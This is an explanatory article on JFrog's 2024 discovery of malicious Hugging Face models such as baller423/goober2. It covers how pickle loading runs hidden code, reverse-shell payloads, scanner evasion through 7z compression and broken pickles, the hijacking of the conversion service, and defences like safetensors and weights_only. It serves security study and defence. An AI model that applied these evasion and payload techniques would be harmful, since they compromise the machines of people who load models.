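# baller423/goober2 and JFrog's 2024 discovery of malicious models on Hugging Face

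## How loading a model file can run code

In late February 2024, the software security company JFrog published *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, which described about 100 AI models on Hugging Face whose files ran hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. People remember the report mostly for its lead example, baller423/goober2, whose file gave an outside server a command line on the victim's machine. Researchers had uploaded models with hidden code before, but that code usually did something harmless, such as opening the calculator, to show that the attack worked.

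Loading the file was enough to run the malicious code, even if the victim never ran the model. This was possible because of the file's format and what Python does when it opens such a file.

### The Hugging Face Hub

The Hugging Face Hub is a site owned by the company Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download AI models and datasets. Each model has its own repository, a folder with a version history. It typically holds a model card (a page that describes the model), a configuration file that sets out the model's architecture, and one or more large files of weights, the arrays of numbers that make up a trained model. For models made with PyTorch, the main framework for building AI models, the weights file is often named pytorch_model.bin.

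*Paws in the Pickle Jar*, an analysis by security researchers at the software company Splunk, reports that the Hub held about 148,000 public models and datasets in late March 2023. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, counted 752,269 models there in July 2024, compared with 41,346 on Spark NLP, the next largest site on their list. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) gives a figure of 2.7 million for April 2026.

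Engineers and companies load strangers' files because training a model from scratch takes a lot of computing power, as *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. They use the models others have trained directly or train them a little further for their own task. With Hugging Face's transformers library, a user only has to call a function named from_pretrained with the name of a repository, and the library fetches the files and builds the model. Zhao and colleagues assume in their threat model that users generally trust a well-known hub and put convenience ahead of security checks. They did not measure this, but it is plausible because loading a model takes one line of code and looks like downloading data.

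### Pickle files as programs

A program saves objects to a file by converting them to a string of bytes (serialization) and loads them by rebuilding them from those bytes (deserialization). Python has a built-in format for this called pickle. PyTorch adopted it as the default for saved models, and by Splunk's count, PyTorch files and other pickles made up 83.5% of the models on the Hub in March 2023.

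A pickle file contains instructions for building data, whereas many file formats describe the data itself. Python carries out these instructions in order on a small virtual machine, which adds values to the top of a stack and takes them off. *Never a dill moment* (2021), an early warning about pickled models from the security firm Trail of Bits, traces the instructions for a list containing the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary that maps 3 to 4. The machine puts an empty list on the stack, followed by a marker, the 1, the "2", an empty dictionary, the 3 and the 4. One instruction then moves the 3 and the 4 into the dictionary, and another moves everything above the marker into the list. The STOP instruction ends the program, and the value on top of the stack is the loaded object.

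Nothing in that trace is dangerous. The machine cannot loop, test a condition or even add two numbers, and Trail of Bits grants that a reader might reasonably take such a limited thing to be safe. The trouble comes from two other instructions:

- GLOBAL takes the name of a Python module and the name of a function or class inside it, imports it, and puts it on the stack. A newer variant, STACK_GLOBAL, does the same with names that are already on the stack.
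- REDUCE takes a function and a set of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back.

Both have a legitimate use. Most objects in a real program are more complicated than lists and numbers, and the simplest way to rebuild one is often to call a function that makes it. A class can therefore define a method called __reduce__, which controls how pickle saves its objects. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the method normally returns a function and the arguments to call it with, plus up to four optional items. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the intended use with a class for arrays of weights, whose __reduce__ method returns a function that reads weights from disk and the name of the file to read. Python writes the function's name and the file name into the pickle when it saves the object, then calls the function with that file name when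 it loads the pickle.

Nothing in the format requires the function to have anything to do with the object. Here is a class whose __reduce__ method names Python's ordinary print function:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting(), protocol=0)
pickle.loads(data)
```

The second-to-last line saves a Greeting object in the oldest and most readable version of the format. The last line loads it, and the word "hello" appears on the screen. Python's pickletools module can list the instructions in a pickle without carrying them out. Leaving aside some bookkeeping instructions that store values for reuse, there are six:

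```
    0: c    GLOBAL     '__builtin__ print'
   19: (    MARK
   20: V        UNICODE    'hello'
   27: t        TUPLE      (MARK at 19)
   28: R    REDUCE
   29: .    STOP
```

The number on the left is the position in the file, and the character after it is the byte that stands for the instruction. GLOBAL looks up Python's built-in print function and puts it on the stack. MARK places a marker, and UNICODE adds the text "hello" above it. TUPLE gathers everything above the marker into a tuple of arguments, here just "hello". REDUCE takes the tuple and the print function off the stack and calls print("hello"), which displays the word. The call returns None, Python's empty value, which goes on the stack, and STOP returns it as the loaded object.

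The __reduce__ method ran once, on the computer of the person who saved the object, and pickle wrote only its return value to the file. The name Greeting does not appear in the file, and someone can load it without having the class.

In this example the user gets None instead of the object they expected, and might wonder why. An attacker can avoid this by adding code to a file while keeping its original contents. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this by inserting extra instructions before an ordinary pickled sentence. Loading the file runs the inserted code, which prints a message, and then returns the original sentence intact. A model can carry a payload (hidden code that runs on the machine loading the file) in the same way and still work.

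The one real restriction is that a file can only refer to functions that already exist on the machine that loads it, because pickle stores functions by name. This doesn't help much, since Python's built-in exec function runs any text it receives as Python code. In the Hugging Face demonstration, GLOBAL fetches exec, the file supplies the code as text, and REDUCE calls exec on that text. Trail of Bits adds that GLOBAL is risky even without REDUCE, since importing a Python module runs the code at its top level.

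### What torch.load did with a PyTorch file

PyTorch users load a saved model with a function called torch.load, which the transformers library also commonly used. In the source code for PyTorch 2.2, the current version when JFrog's report came out, torch.load first checks whether the file is a zip archive, the format of newer PyTorch files. If so, it passes a record named data.pkl from the archive to an unpickler built on Python's pickle module. The large arrays of numbers are stored in separate records, and the unpickler fetches each one when an instruction in data.pkl refers to it. Files in PyTorch's older layouts are handled by different code but are also loaded with pickle.

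So the raw numbers in the weights were inert, and the risk was in the small record that described how to put them together. PyTorch customized the step that looks up names for GLOBAL, but only for compatibility. Its version handled names containing "Storage" (PyTorch's containers for raw numbers) and one module that had moved. It passed every other name to Python's standard lookup, which by default imports any class or function named in the data.

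*DITTO* (2026) divides loading such a model into three stages: the framework locates the pickle, the pickle machine carries out its instructions, and the resulting objects form the model. A payload runs in the second stage, before the model is complete. A user who loaded a file only to look at the model's structure would still run the payload.

PyTorch's developers warned in the version 2.2 description of torch.load that the function uses pickle and that malicious data can run arbitrary code. An optional setting, weights_only, restricted what a file could call, but it was off by default. When the project later decided to change that default, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki described the old one as "inherently unsafe" in *BC-Breaking Change*.

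### Keras models and their Lambda layers

The problem also affected formats other than pickle, including those used by TensorFlow Keras, a rival framework to PyTorch. JFrog ranked Keras models as the second most common type on the Hub, far behind PyTorch models. In March 2023, Splunk counted 6,840 files with the Keras extension .h5 and 218,886 PyTorch files.

A neural network consists of layers, and Keras has a layer type called Lambda that lets the author use any Python function as a layer. Keras has to save that function in the model file. Zhao and colleagues trace the risk to marshal, a Python module that exists mainly to store compiled Python code. The file for a model with a Lambda layer contains the compiled function itself, whereas a pickle contains arguments and the name of a function that the loading machine already has.

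Whether that function ran depended on the software that opened the file. The transformers library loaded only a TensorFlow model's weights, not its architecture, so code in a Lambda layer would not run. JFrog pointed out that loading the same file with the regular Keras functions would still run the code. Hugging Face suggested TensorFlow weights as a way to avoid pickle. If a repository offered its weights in the format of TensorFlow or Flax, another framework, a user could use from_pretrained to load them into a PyTorch model.

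Zhao and colleagues sorted fifteen model formats by whether they can carry code. They rated five as insecure (pickle and its close relatives in Python) and four as partly vulnerable (all from TensorFlow and Keras). They knew of no way to inject code into the other six, which included safetensors, Hugging Face's format for weights.

### Warnings and scans before the report

Security researchers had been demonstrating attacks through pickle since 2011, so they knew the risk well by 2024. The Python documentation warns near the top of the page: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." But a person who loads a model with from_pretrained never calls pickle directly and may not know that it is involved.

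Trail of Bits raised the issue with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021 and recommended a safer way of saving models. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding more warnings, and that users were responsible for making sure a third party's model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits thought this was not enough, partly because many people who use machine learning have no background in computer security.

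Two years later there was still little sign of actual attacks. Splunk searched a sample of more than 800 files for potentially dangerous imports, found 39 such imports, and concluded that less than 1% of the files were risky. That figure is hard to explain unless a few files accounted for most of the imports, since 39 in 800 is closer to 5%. A risky import does not prove bad intent, and Splunk reported no strong evidence that anyone was exploiting shared models maliciously.

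Hugging Face was running three automatic scans on the Hub by the time of JFrog's report. The malware scan used ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that, according to Hugging Face, did not cover pickle exploits. The secrets scan looked for sensitive information in uploaded files. The pickle scan read the instructions in each pickle file without executing them, much as pickletools did in the example above, and collected the names of everything the file would import. The Hub displayed those names next to the file and highlighted any that looked suspicious.

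Pickled models normally contain imports and calls, so the scan had to judge them by name. Hugging Face maintained its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and told users that the scan was "not 100% foolproof" and that they were responsible for checking files themselves. It also advised them to load models from people they trusted and to look for signed uploads, but noted that a signature shows where a file came from and does not guarantee that it is safe.

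When the pickle scan found something dangerous, the Hub marked the file as "unsafe" but still let users download it and load it at their own risk. This may be partly because the lists were uncertain, though JFrog did not explain why.

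## What JFrog reported in February 2024

JFrog found the roughly 100 malicious models with its own scanner, which checked every new model on the Hub several times a day and focused on model files. The report's author, David Cohen, specializes in malware research, according to JFrog's *David Cohen, Sr Security Researcher*.

Sources differ slightly on when the report came out. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024), a digest of a BleepingComputer story about the findings, is time-stamped 22:12 on 28 February, so JFrog must have published by then. The security news site Cyware listed JFrog's report under 29 February.

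### About 100 models

JFrog rated PyTorch and Keras models the riskiest because they are popular and researchers had already published ways to run code through them. About 95% of the malicious models it found were PyTorch and 5% were Keras, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024). JFrog wrote that Keras followed "closely" behind PyTorch, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 19 to 1.

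The split is weak evidence about which framework attackers prefer. In Splunk's March 2023 count, Keras .h5 files made up about 3% of the PyTorch and .h5 files combined, so 5% is roughly what one would expect if malicious uploads had the same mix as uploads overall.

*Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, breaks the models down by payload. About half were capable of "object hijacking", and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to an outside server that lets someone at the server run commands on the machine. The text of JFrog's report doesn't define object hijacking, so it is unclear what about 50 of the models would have done to a user.

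JFrog also did not say how many models it had scanned. Security Boulevard mentions more than 500,000 models on the Hub at the time. If JFrog scanned all of them, about one in 5,000 was malicious.

### The code in baller423/goober2

A new user called baller423 had uploaded goober2 as a PyTorch model. JFrog analyzed the file with fickling, a Trail of Bits tool that converts pickle instructions into readable Python. JFrog recovered a payload of a little over 40 lines, which the uploader had apparently inserted with pickle's \_\_reduce\_\_ method. The code set the address of an outside server and then checked whether the machine was running Windows.

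On Linux, macOS or any other system, the code started a background thread that connected to the server. It attached the Python program's input, output and error messages to that connection and opened a command shell. The server's operator could then type commands into the shell and see their output.

On Windows, the code kept trying to connect to the server until it succeeded. Then it started PowerShell, a command-line program. One thread passed text from the server to PowerShell, and another sent PowerShell's output back one character at a time.

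Either way, the operator could do anything that the person who loaded the model could do from a command line, including reading files and saved passwords, copying code and data, installing other software, and trying to reach other machines on the same network. JFrog called this full control of the machine, which is strictly accurate only if the account running Python has administrator rights.

This set goober2 apart from researchers' usual harmless demonstrations, which might open a web page or send a signal to a server. JFrog found one such demonstration, paclove/pytorchTest, that opened the calculator on a Mac.

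### Was the backdoor silent and persistent?

JFrog used the words "silent backdoor" in the title of its report and warned that victims would be "utterly unaware". BleepingComputer wrote of a "persistent backdoor", and Rigby repeated the phrase in *Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Backdoor Users' Machines*, on a website for security researchers. The phrase usually means a backdoor that is still there after the machine restarts.

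The code JFrog published only partly supports the word "silent" and doesn't support "persistent". This assessment comes from reading the code without running it.

On Windows, the payload would probably have made loading hang. The code that keeps trying to connect to the server runs in the main program, so loading can't continue until a connection succeeds. After that, the last line waits for PowerShell to close. Big models are slow to load anyway, so a user might not become suspicious for a while.

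On other systems, loading could continue because the connection ran in the background. But the code redirected the input and output of the whole Python program, so anything the program then printed would go to the attacker's server instead of the user's terminal. A notebook user would probably notice less, since notebooks display output by a different route. If the server was down, an error message about the failed connection would appear. The payload didn't encrypt its traffic, so a company monitoring its network could have seen the commands.

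The code doesn't save anything to disk, add itself to the programs that run at startup, or create a new account. It also doesn't try to reconnect if an established connection drops. Restarting the machine would end the attack unless the operator had already used the command line to install something more durable.

The goober2 model file stays on the victim's disk, and its payload runs each time someone loads the file. A server that loaded goober2 automatically at startup would reconnect after every restart.

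### Who uploaded the models

The address in goober2 belonged to KREONET, a network that serves universities and research institutes in South Korea. JFrog took this as possible evidence that researchers were involved. The evidence is fairly weak, because the address identifies the network and not the person using it. Someone could have broken into a university machine and used it as a relay.

*Some Models Pose Security Risk* incorrectly described KREONET as the apparent origin of goober2 "and many other flagged models". JFrog linked only goober2 to the network, and the KREONET address was where a victim's machine would connect, which wasn't necessarily where the upload came from. The paper also gave the uploader's name as "baller23" instead of "baller423".

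After goober2 disappeared, JFrog found the same payload in other models. One was star23/baller13, which differed from goober2 only in the server's address and port. This time the address led to a data center. JFrog suggested, based on the similar names, that the two accounts might be connected. The matching code is limited evidence of a connection, since anyone who had one of the models could extract the payload and change the address.

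Zhao and colleagues later found ten malicious models from star23, with servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. They thought the attackers might be using proxy servers to hide their location. They treated the models as a real attack even though the uploader had labeled them "for research use".

The label is part of the best evidence for the innocent explanation. The model card for baller13 said only "do not download", which star23 added on 13 January 2024 in an edit titled *Create README.md*. The version history on Hugging Face shows that the card went up before the model file, so it wasn't a response to complaints about that model. On 14 December 2023, star23 had given baller12 a card that said "no download".

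JFrog concluded that the uploaders "may be researchers or AI practitioners". It added that if so, they had broken a basic rule of security research against publishing working exploits, because the code tried to connect to a real address.

But a warning on the card doesn't rule out an attack. samuzaffar99 complained in *Ethical issue(s)* that another star23 model, baller8, was "being used to target exposed endpoints" that could download and load a model. These would be servers on the open internet that load whatever model a visitor names. An attacker could send baller8's name to a vulnerable server without persuading anyone to choose the model, so the warning would keep bystanders away without protecting the targets. This is speculative, but it would also explain why the uploader made no effort to make the models look useful.

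JFrog tried to learn more by setting up a honeypot, a decoy machine for watching what an attacker does. The honeypot ran on a server with no access to sensitive networks and held fake secrets and the kinds of programs a data scientist would have. It connected to the attacker's server but received no commands, and the connection dropped after a day.

So the server was live and accepting connections, but the experiment doesn't show whether a researcher or an attacker was running it. A researcher who only wanted to see whether the payload worked would have had no reason to send commands. An attacker might have recognized the decoy or not been paying attention at the time.

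### Takedowns and possible victims

The goober2 repository was already gone when JFrog published its report. JFrog wrote that the user had "since [been] deleted" and that the model "was removed". It did not say whether Hugging Face or the uploader did this.

On 14 December 2023, more than two months before JFrog's report, v2ray (2023) confronted baller8's uploader in *Hello you little fucker*, a post on the model's discussion page, and guessed that they were from Brescia, Italy. v2ray included part of an internet address but didn't explain where the address came from. The discussion list has three complaints about baller8, two from v2ray and one from samuzaffar99. Hugging Face eventually blocked the model, and the model's page then carried the notice "This model contains malicious code."

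JFrog wrote that the complaints indicated the users "were victims of this model", but neither user described stolen data, a compromised machine or any other loss. They could have found the payload by inspecting the file, or by noticing a failed attempt to make one of their servers load it.

The saved copy of the thread doesn't show who replied to samuzaffar99 with "you got hit too?" The reply sounds like it came from another victim, but it could even have been a taunt from the uploader, star23, who apparently joined the conversation. The star23 profile page on Hugging Face lists the thread among the account's activity. The complaints make it plausible that somebody used baller8 against real servers, but they don't establish that it worked.

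The third model, baller13, was still up when JFrog wrote its report. Its Hugging Face discussion page lists a report from Luc Georges, under the username mcpotato. Hugging Face's profile page *Luc Georges* shows that mcpotato belongs to the company's staff and security groups. About a year after the upload, people could still browse at least part of the repository's history, though they may not have been able to download the model file.

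A public statement from Hugging Face about the 2024 report is hard to find, but the company already had a relationship with JFrog, according to JFrog Security's chief technology officer, Asaf Karas. He said in DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*, an announcement of the two companies' 2025 scanning partnership, that they had been working together since 2023.

### How many of the 100 were attacks?

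JFrog wrote that its count covered only models with "real, harmful payloads" and left out false positives. Later in the report, it wrote that most "malicious" payloads were from researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting security flaws, trying to run code for "seemingly legitimate purposes".

These statements are hard to reconcile. The second may have covered everything the scanner found, including harmless demonstrations that JFrog left out of the 100. In that case, all 100 could be dangerous, but the report doesn't make this clear. Or JFrog may have counted any model with working hidden code, whatever the uploader's purpose. BleepingComputer took JFrog to mean that some of the malicious uploads could be security research.

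There would have been only about 20 reverse shells, which are the clearest cases of harmful code. A few people may have been responsible for most of them. If JFrog's count included all ten of the star23 models that Zhao and colleagues found, that one account uploaded about half of the reverse shells.

Zhao and colleagues had checked 705,991 models with their own scanner by July 2024 and identified 91 as malicious, a total similar to JFrog's. But their breakdown included a category for proofs of concept, which are harmless demonstrations that an attack works. So their result supports JFrog's rough figure for models with suspicious hidden code, but it doesn't show that there were about 100 real attacks.

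JFrog had itself uploaded one such model, MustEr/m3e_biased, which used the Python module runpy to run code without triggering Hugging Face's scanner. JFrog disclosed this in the report and presented the model as a demonstration, but didn't say whether it had included the model in the count. Zhao and colleagues used another model from the same account, MustEr/gpt2-elite, to illustrate how their scanner extracts potentially malicious code, so researchers' test models can end up in other researchers' results.

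The headlines mostly omitted this uncertainty. BleepingComputer's story changed JFrog's "around 100" to "at least 100". The Hacker News used "Over 100" in its headline and "As many as 100" in the text, as reproduced in Vumetric's *Over 100 Malicious AI/ML Models Found on Hugging Face Platform* (2024). Dark Reading's *Hugging Face AI Platform Riddled With 100 Malicious Code-Execution Models* made the problem sound widespread, although 100 models were a tiny share of the Hub.

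JFrog also had a commercial interest in the subject. The report ends by promoting JFrog Artifactory, which companies can use to block downloads of malicious models. By 2025, Karas was describing the early 2024 finds as "intentionally malicious models", without mentioning that researchers might have made them.

JFrog's interest is a reason to be careful with its count and its more dramatic language. That interest matters less for goober2, because JFrog published the full payload and anyone who knows Python can see what it does. Zhao and colleagues also found a very similar payload in star23/baller10.

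## Safer formats, loaders and scanners, 2024 to 2025

Pickle files could still run code when loaded after goober2 was deleted, so anyone could upload another file like it. A lasting fix required moving weights into a format that can't carry code, restricting which functions torch.load could call, or getting better at detecting malicious files. Work on all three had begun before JFrog's report.

### How safetensors works

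Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* sets out the structure of a file:

- The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
- The next N bytes hold the header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For each array of weights, the header lists a name, a number type, a shape and a byte range. The range gives the array's first byte and the byte just after its last one, counting from the end of the header.
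- The rest of the file holds the raw numbers.

Suppose a model has a single array called "weight", with 2 rows and 3 columns of 32-bit floats. Each float takes 4 bytes, so the six numbers take 24 bytes. The header would be:

```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

This text is 62 bytes long, so N is 62 and the whole file is 8 + 62 + 24 = 94 bytes. A program may also pad the header with spaces, which makes N a little larger. The file stores the numbers row by row. To read the first number of the second row, a program skips the 12 bytes of data taken up by the three numbers before it and reads the 4 bytes starting 82 bytes into the file.

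The loader reads N, reads the header, and turns each listed range of bytes into an array of the right type and shape. The format has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL or REDUCE, so the loader never calls a function that the file names. The header can include extra notes, but only as text. The loader would treat an array name such as "os.system" as an ordinary label.

The drawback is that the file doesn't contain the model's architecture, so the program has to build the model from separate code and then fill in the weights. That code normally comes from a library the user has already installed, but some repositories supply their own, which brings back the risk of running a stranger's code.

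### The 2023 security review

A safe format can still have a buggy loader, so Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI arranged for Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library in March 2023. Two consultants spent a week on the review. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none rated high severity.

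The most notable flaw was that the safetensors loader accepted extra data after the last array. An attacker could use this to make one file valid in two formats. The reviewers built safetensors files that were also valid PDF, ZIP or Keras files. One program might then load a clean safetensors model while another loaded a backdoored Keras model from the same file. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject extra data, and the current specification doesn't allow gaps between arrays either.

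By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. It left the tenth, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch produces them.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasized that the review had found no critical flaw that let a file run code. Dahlgren and colleagues were less positive and described "significant flaws". Both descriptions are fair, since the flaws mostly involved crashes and files that different programs read differently. EleutherAI acknowledged that no review can prove a library has no flaws.

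### How many models still use pickle

In 2023, EleutherAI also described a plan for the transformers library to install safetensors automatically and, within a few months, save models in that format by default. The move away from pickle therefore began before JFrog's report. The report may have sped it up, but the adoption figures don't show whether it did.

Pickle has been slow to disappear. Kellas and colleagues used ten snapshots from January 2023 to March 2025 to track Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The last snapshot covered 16,661 repositories, and 44.9% of them still contained a pickle model. They report that 21% had only pickle models, but elsewhere they count 4,553 such repositories, which would be 27%. The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

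Users downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but these were less risky because the transformers library loads the safetensors file by default.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the Hub, used by "tens of thousands of models", a vague figure for a site with millions. Hugging Face transferred the project to the foundation that also hosts PyTorch, and said it was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself could save models as safetensors.

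### The conversion service

To help people switch, Hugging Face ran a web service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could request a conversion by entering the name of any public repository. The service downloaded the repository's pytorch_model.bin file, loaded it, saved the weights in the new format, and used a bot account called SFconvertbot to propose adding the new file to the repository.

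Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service loaded the original file with torch.load, so a malicious model could run code on the machine that was converting it to the safer format. In February 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, a report from the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed that this worked on the live service.

HiddenLayer put a payload into a copy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model. The first attempt, on a local copy of the conversion service, failed because the script checked whether the new file was about the same size as the old one. But the payload ran before that check, so HiddenLayer made it replace the checking function with a harmless one, and the conversion succeeded. On the live service, another payload contacted a server outside Hugging Face.

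The service stored the bot's access token, which works like a password, where the payload could read it. An attacker could have sent the token to an outside server and used it to propose changes to any repository as an official Hugging Face bot. HiddenLayer said it did not take the token.

HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could tamper with every later conversion, including those of private models. The evidence for this is less direct, because HiddenLayer tested it on a simple imitation of the service, where a function it had replaced stayed replaced after a page refresh.

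The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes, so a hijacked bot could have done a lot of damage. That isn't evidence that anyone hijacked it, and HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model it discussed.

Dahlgren and colleagues had warned about the same torch.load call a year earlier. They left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the conversion script on the Hub. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt in response, and the researchers counted the problem as resolved. But the prompt only helped people who ran the script themselves, and it now suggests using the hosted service for untrusted files.

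HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to shut down the service or add safeguards. Hugging Face's published code for the service now loads files with weights_only=True, which should block a payload like HiddenLayer's. It is unclear when Hugging Face made this change.

### PyTorch's new default

PyTorch had offered the weights_only setting since late 2022, and in version 2.4 it started warning that the default would change. Version 2.6, which Weekly Project News dates to January 29, 2025, turned the setting on by default. PyTorch called this an "important security improvement" and warned that it would break some existing code.

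mikaylagawarecki justified the change by pointing to an incident at ByteDance, in which an intern had attacked large training runs by putting malicious code into saved models, among other things. The post did not mention JFrog's report.

With the setting on, PyTorch reads pickle instructions with its own restricted pickle interpreter. When an instruction names a function, PyTorch checks the name against a short list of functions needed to rebuild ordinary arrays, and stops with an error if it isn't there. The Hub's pickle scan does the reverse, looking for names known to be dangerous. An attacker who finds a dangerous function that nobody has thought of can get past the scan, but PyTorch will still reject the function because it isn't on the list.

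PyTorch's developers recommend saving a model as a state_dict, a dictionary that matches each array of weights to its name. Plain state_dicts still load normally, but files that contain an entire pickled model object do not, and files with NumPy arrays or custom array types may need extra permission. The user can add specific functions to the list of allowed functions or set weights_only to False, which restores the old behavior, including the risk that loading a file runs malicious code.

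This affects quite a few legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed a function missing from the list. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the missing functions belonged to major libraries such as NumPy and transformers.

Some libraries turn off the protection that PyTorch now applies by default. Flair, a library for analyzing text, does so in its loading code because its models won't load otherwise. One of those models has been downloaded more than a million times. People who load it through Flair don't get the protection, and they may not realize it.

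### The flaw in weights_only

In April 2025, users learned that PyTorch's weights_only setting was less safe than the documentation suggested. The researcher Ji'an Zhou had found a way to make a file run code even with the setting on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier versions as affected.

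The most exposed users were those who had tried to be careful. Zhou points out in the advisory on Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* page that users turned on weights_only because they knew that loading without it was unsafe.

PyTorch had fixed the flaw in version 2.6, nearly three months before the database entry appeared. The fix seems to have been a change that stops torch.load from passing some files to a separate loader when weights_only is on. Version 2.6 also turned weights_only on by default. Anyone using an older version had to upgrade to be safe.

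Debian developers later recorded another such flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in which a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code even with PyTorch's weights_only setting on. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.

### How accurate are the scanners?

Someone who uses an old version of PyTorch, or a library that turns weights_only off, still depends on scanners to catch malicious pickles. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Hugging Face chose to make pickle as safe as possible, as a middle ground between banning it and doing nothing.

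The Hub scans pickle files with picklescan, an open-source tool that relies on the names of the functions in a file. But the same function can be harmless or dangerous depending on how the file uses it.

Python's getattr function fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use getattr(os, 'system') to indirectly reach a function that runs commands on the computer, but getattr(Detect, 'forward') just fetches the normal prediction function of an image-recognition model. A scanner that only looks for the name getattr will flag both calls.

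In March 2025, JFrog (2025) announced that it would scan all models on the Hub and show its results there. It had examined the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. One was a harmless test file named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl.

The figure is plausible because malicious models are rare, although JFrog was judging its competitors in an announcement that promotes its own scanner and other products. JFrog's 2024 count implies that roughly one model in 5,000 is malicious. If a scanner wrongly flagged 6% of harmless models, then out of 5,000 models it would flag about 300 harmless ones and at most one malicious one, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false.

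Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page also notes that code in model weights "is not always malicious". JFrog's scanner tries to distinguish malicious code from harmless code by extracting it and analyzing how it uses each function.

JFrog also gave examples of threats that existing scanners missed. The Hub showed zpbrent/transfo-xl as safe, although loading it would download and load a second, malicious model.

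Another of JFrog's examples, MustEr/vgg16_light, is less convincing. It used a Keras Lambda layer to open the Windows calculator, and the Hub had marked it as "suspicious". It came from the same account as the demonstration model that JFrog had uploaded by early 2024. JFrog complained that more than 28,000 models had that label, including one with 3 million downloads a month, so users would learn to ignore the label.

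The Hub added JFrog's scanner to the one it already had from Protect AI, another security company. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear there too. VirusTotal was also adding picklescan to its own service, so clean results from VirusTotal and picklescan may not always be independent.

### The nullifAI models

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models that the Hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe, and named the evasion technique "nullifAI". Like goober2, both contained a reverse shell that adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed address.

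The uploader had compressed the files in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP, which ReversingLabs thought was probably why picklescan missed them. The pickle data was also broken shortly after the payload. To test whether this affected detection, ReversingLabs made a pickle that wrote a text file to disk, and then a second version with one invalid instruction near the end. Picklescan warned about the first version but only reported an error on the second, even though loading the second still created the text file.

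Picklescan missed the payload because it checked whether the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the payload had already run by the time Python reached the broken part of the file.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and updated picklescan to detect threats in broken files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimated from screenshots that the models had by then been available for more than eight months.

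It is unclear whether the 7z-compressed models put anyone in danger. The compression prevented torch.load from opening the files, so a victim would have had to load them another way. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method. Help Net Security noticed that the name of one, glockr1/ballr7, resembled the "baller" names JFrog had reported a year earlier, but a similar name is weak evidence that the same person was responsible.

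Later studies still got malicious models past scanners.

### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to load more legitimate models than PyTorch's weights_only setting does, while still blocking malicious ones. weights_only uses one list of permitted functions for every model unless the user adds to it. PickleBall makes a separate list for each type of model, based on the source code of the library the model is meant to work with.

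The program starts with the model's class, which defines what the model contains. It finds the types of all the model's parts, then the types of their parts, and so on, and records which functions Python needs to rebuild them. This took 9 to 30 seconds per library in tests and has to be repeated only when the library changes.

PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that enforces the list. If a file refers to something that isn't allowed, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even when it contains unneeded leftovers from training.

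The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. They compared it with weights_only and with two scanners: ModelScan, which the Hub uses, and ModelTracer, which loads a model and checks for certain suspicious actions.

| Tool | Harmless models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models rejected (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
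| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |
| weights_only | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |

Both restricted loaders blocked every malicious model, but they also blocked many harmless ones. All 95 harmless models that weights_only rejected came from four libraries. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 models from one of these, Flair, but only 15 of the 51 from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library.

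The perfect rejection rate is weaker evidence about attacks that no scanner has found, because 82 of the malicious models came from earlier scanning studies. Kellas and colleagues built the other two themselves to get past scanners. They also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them properly.

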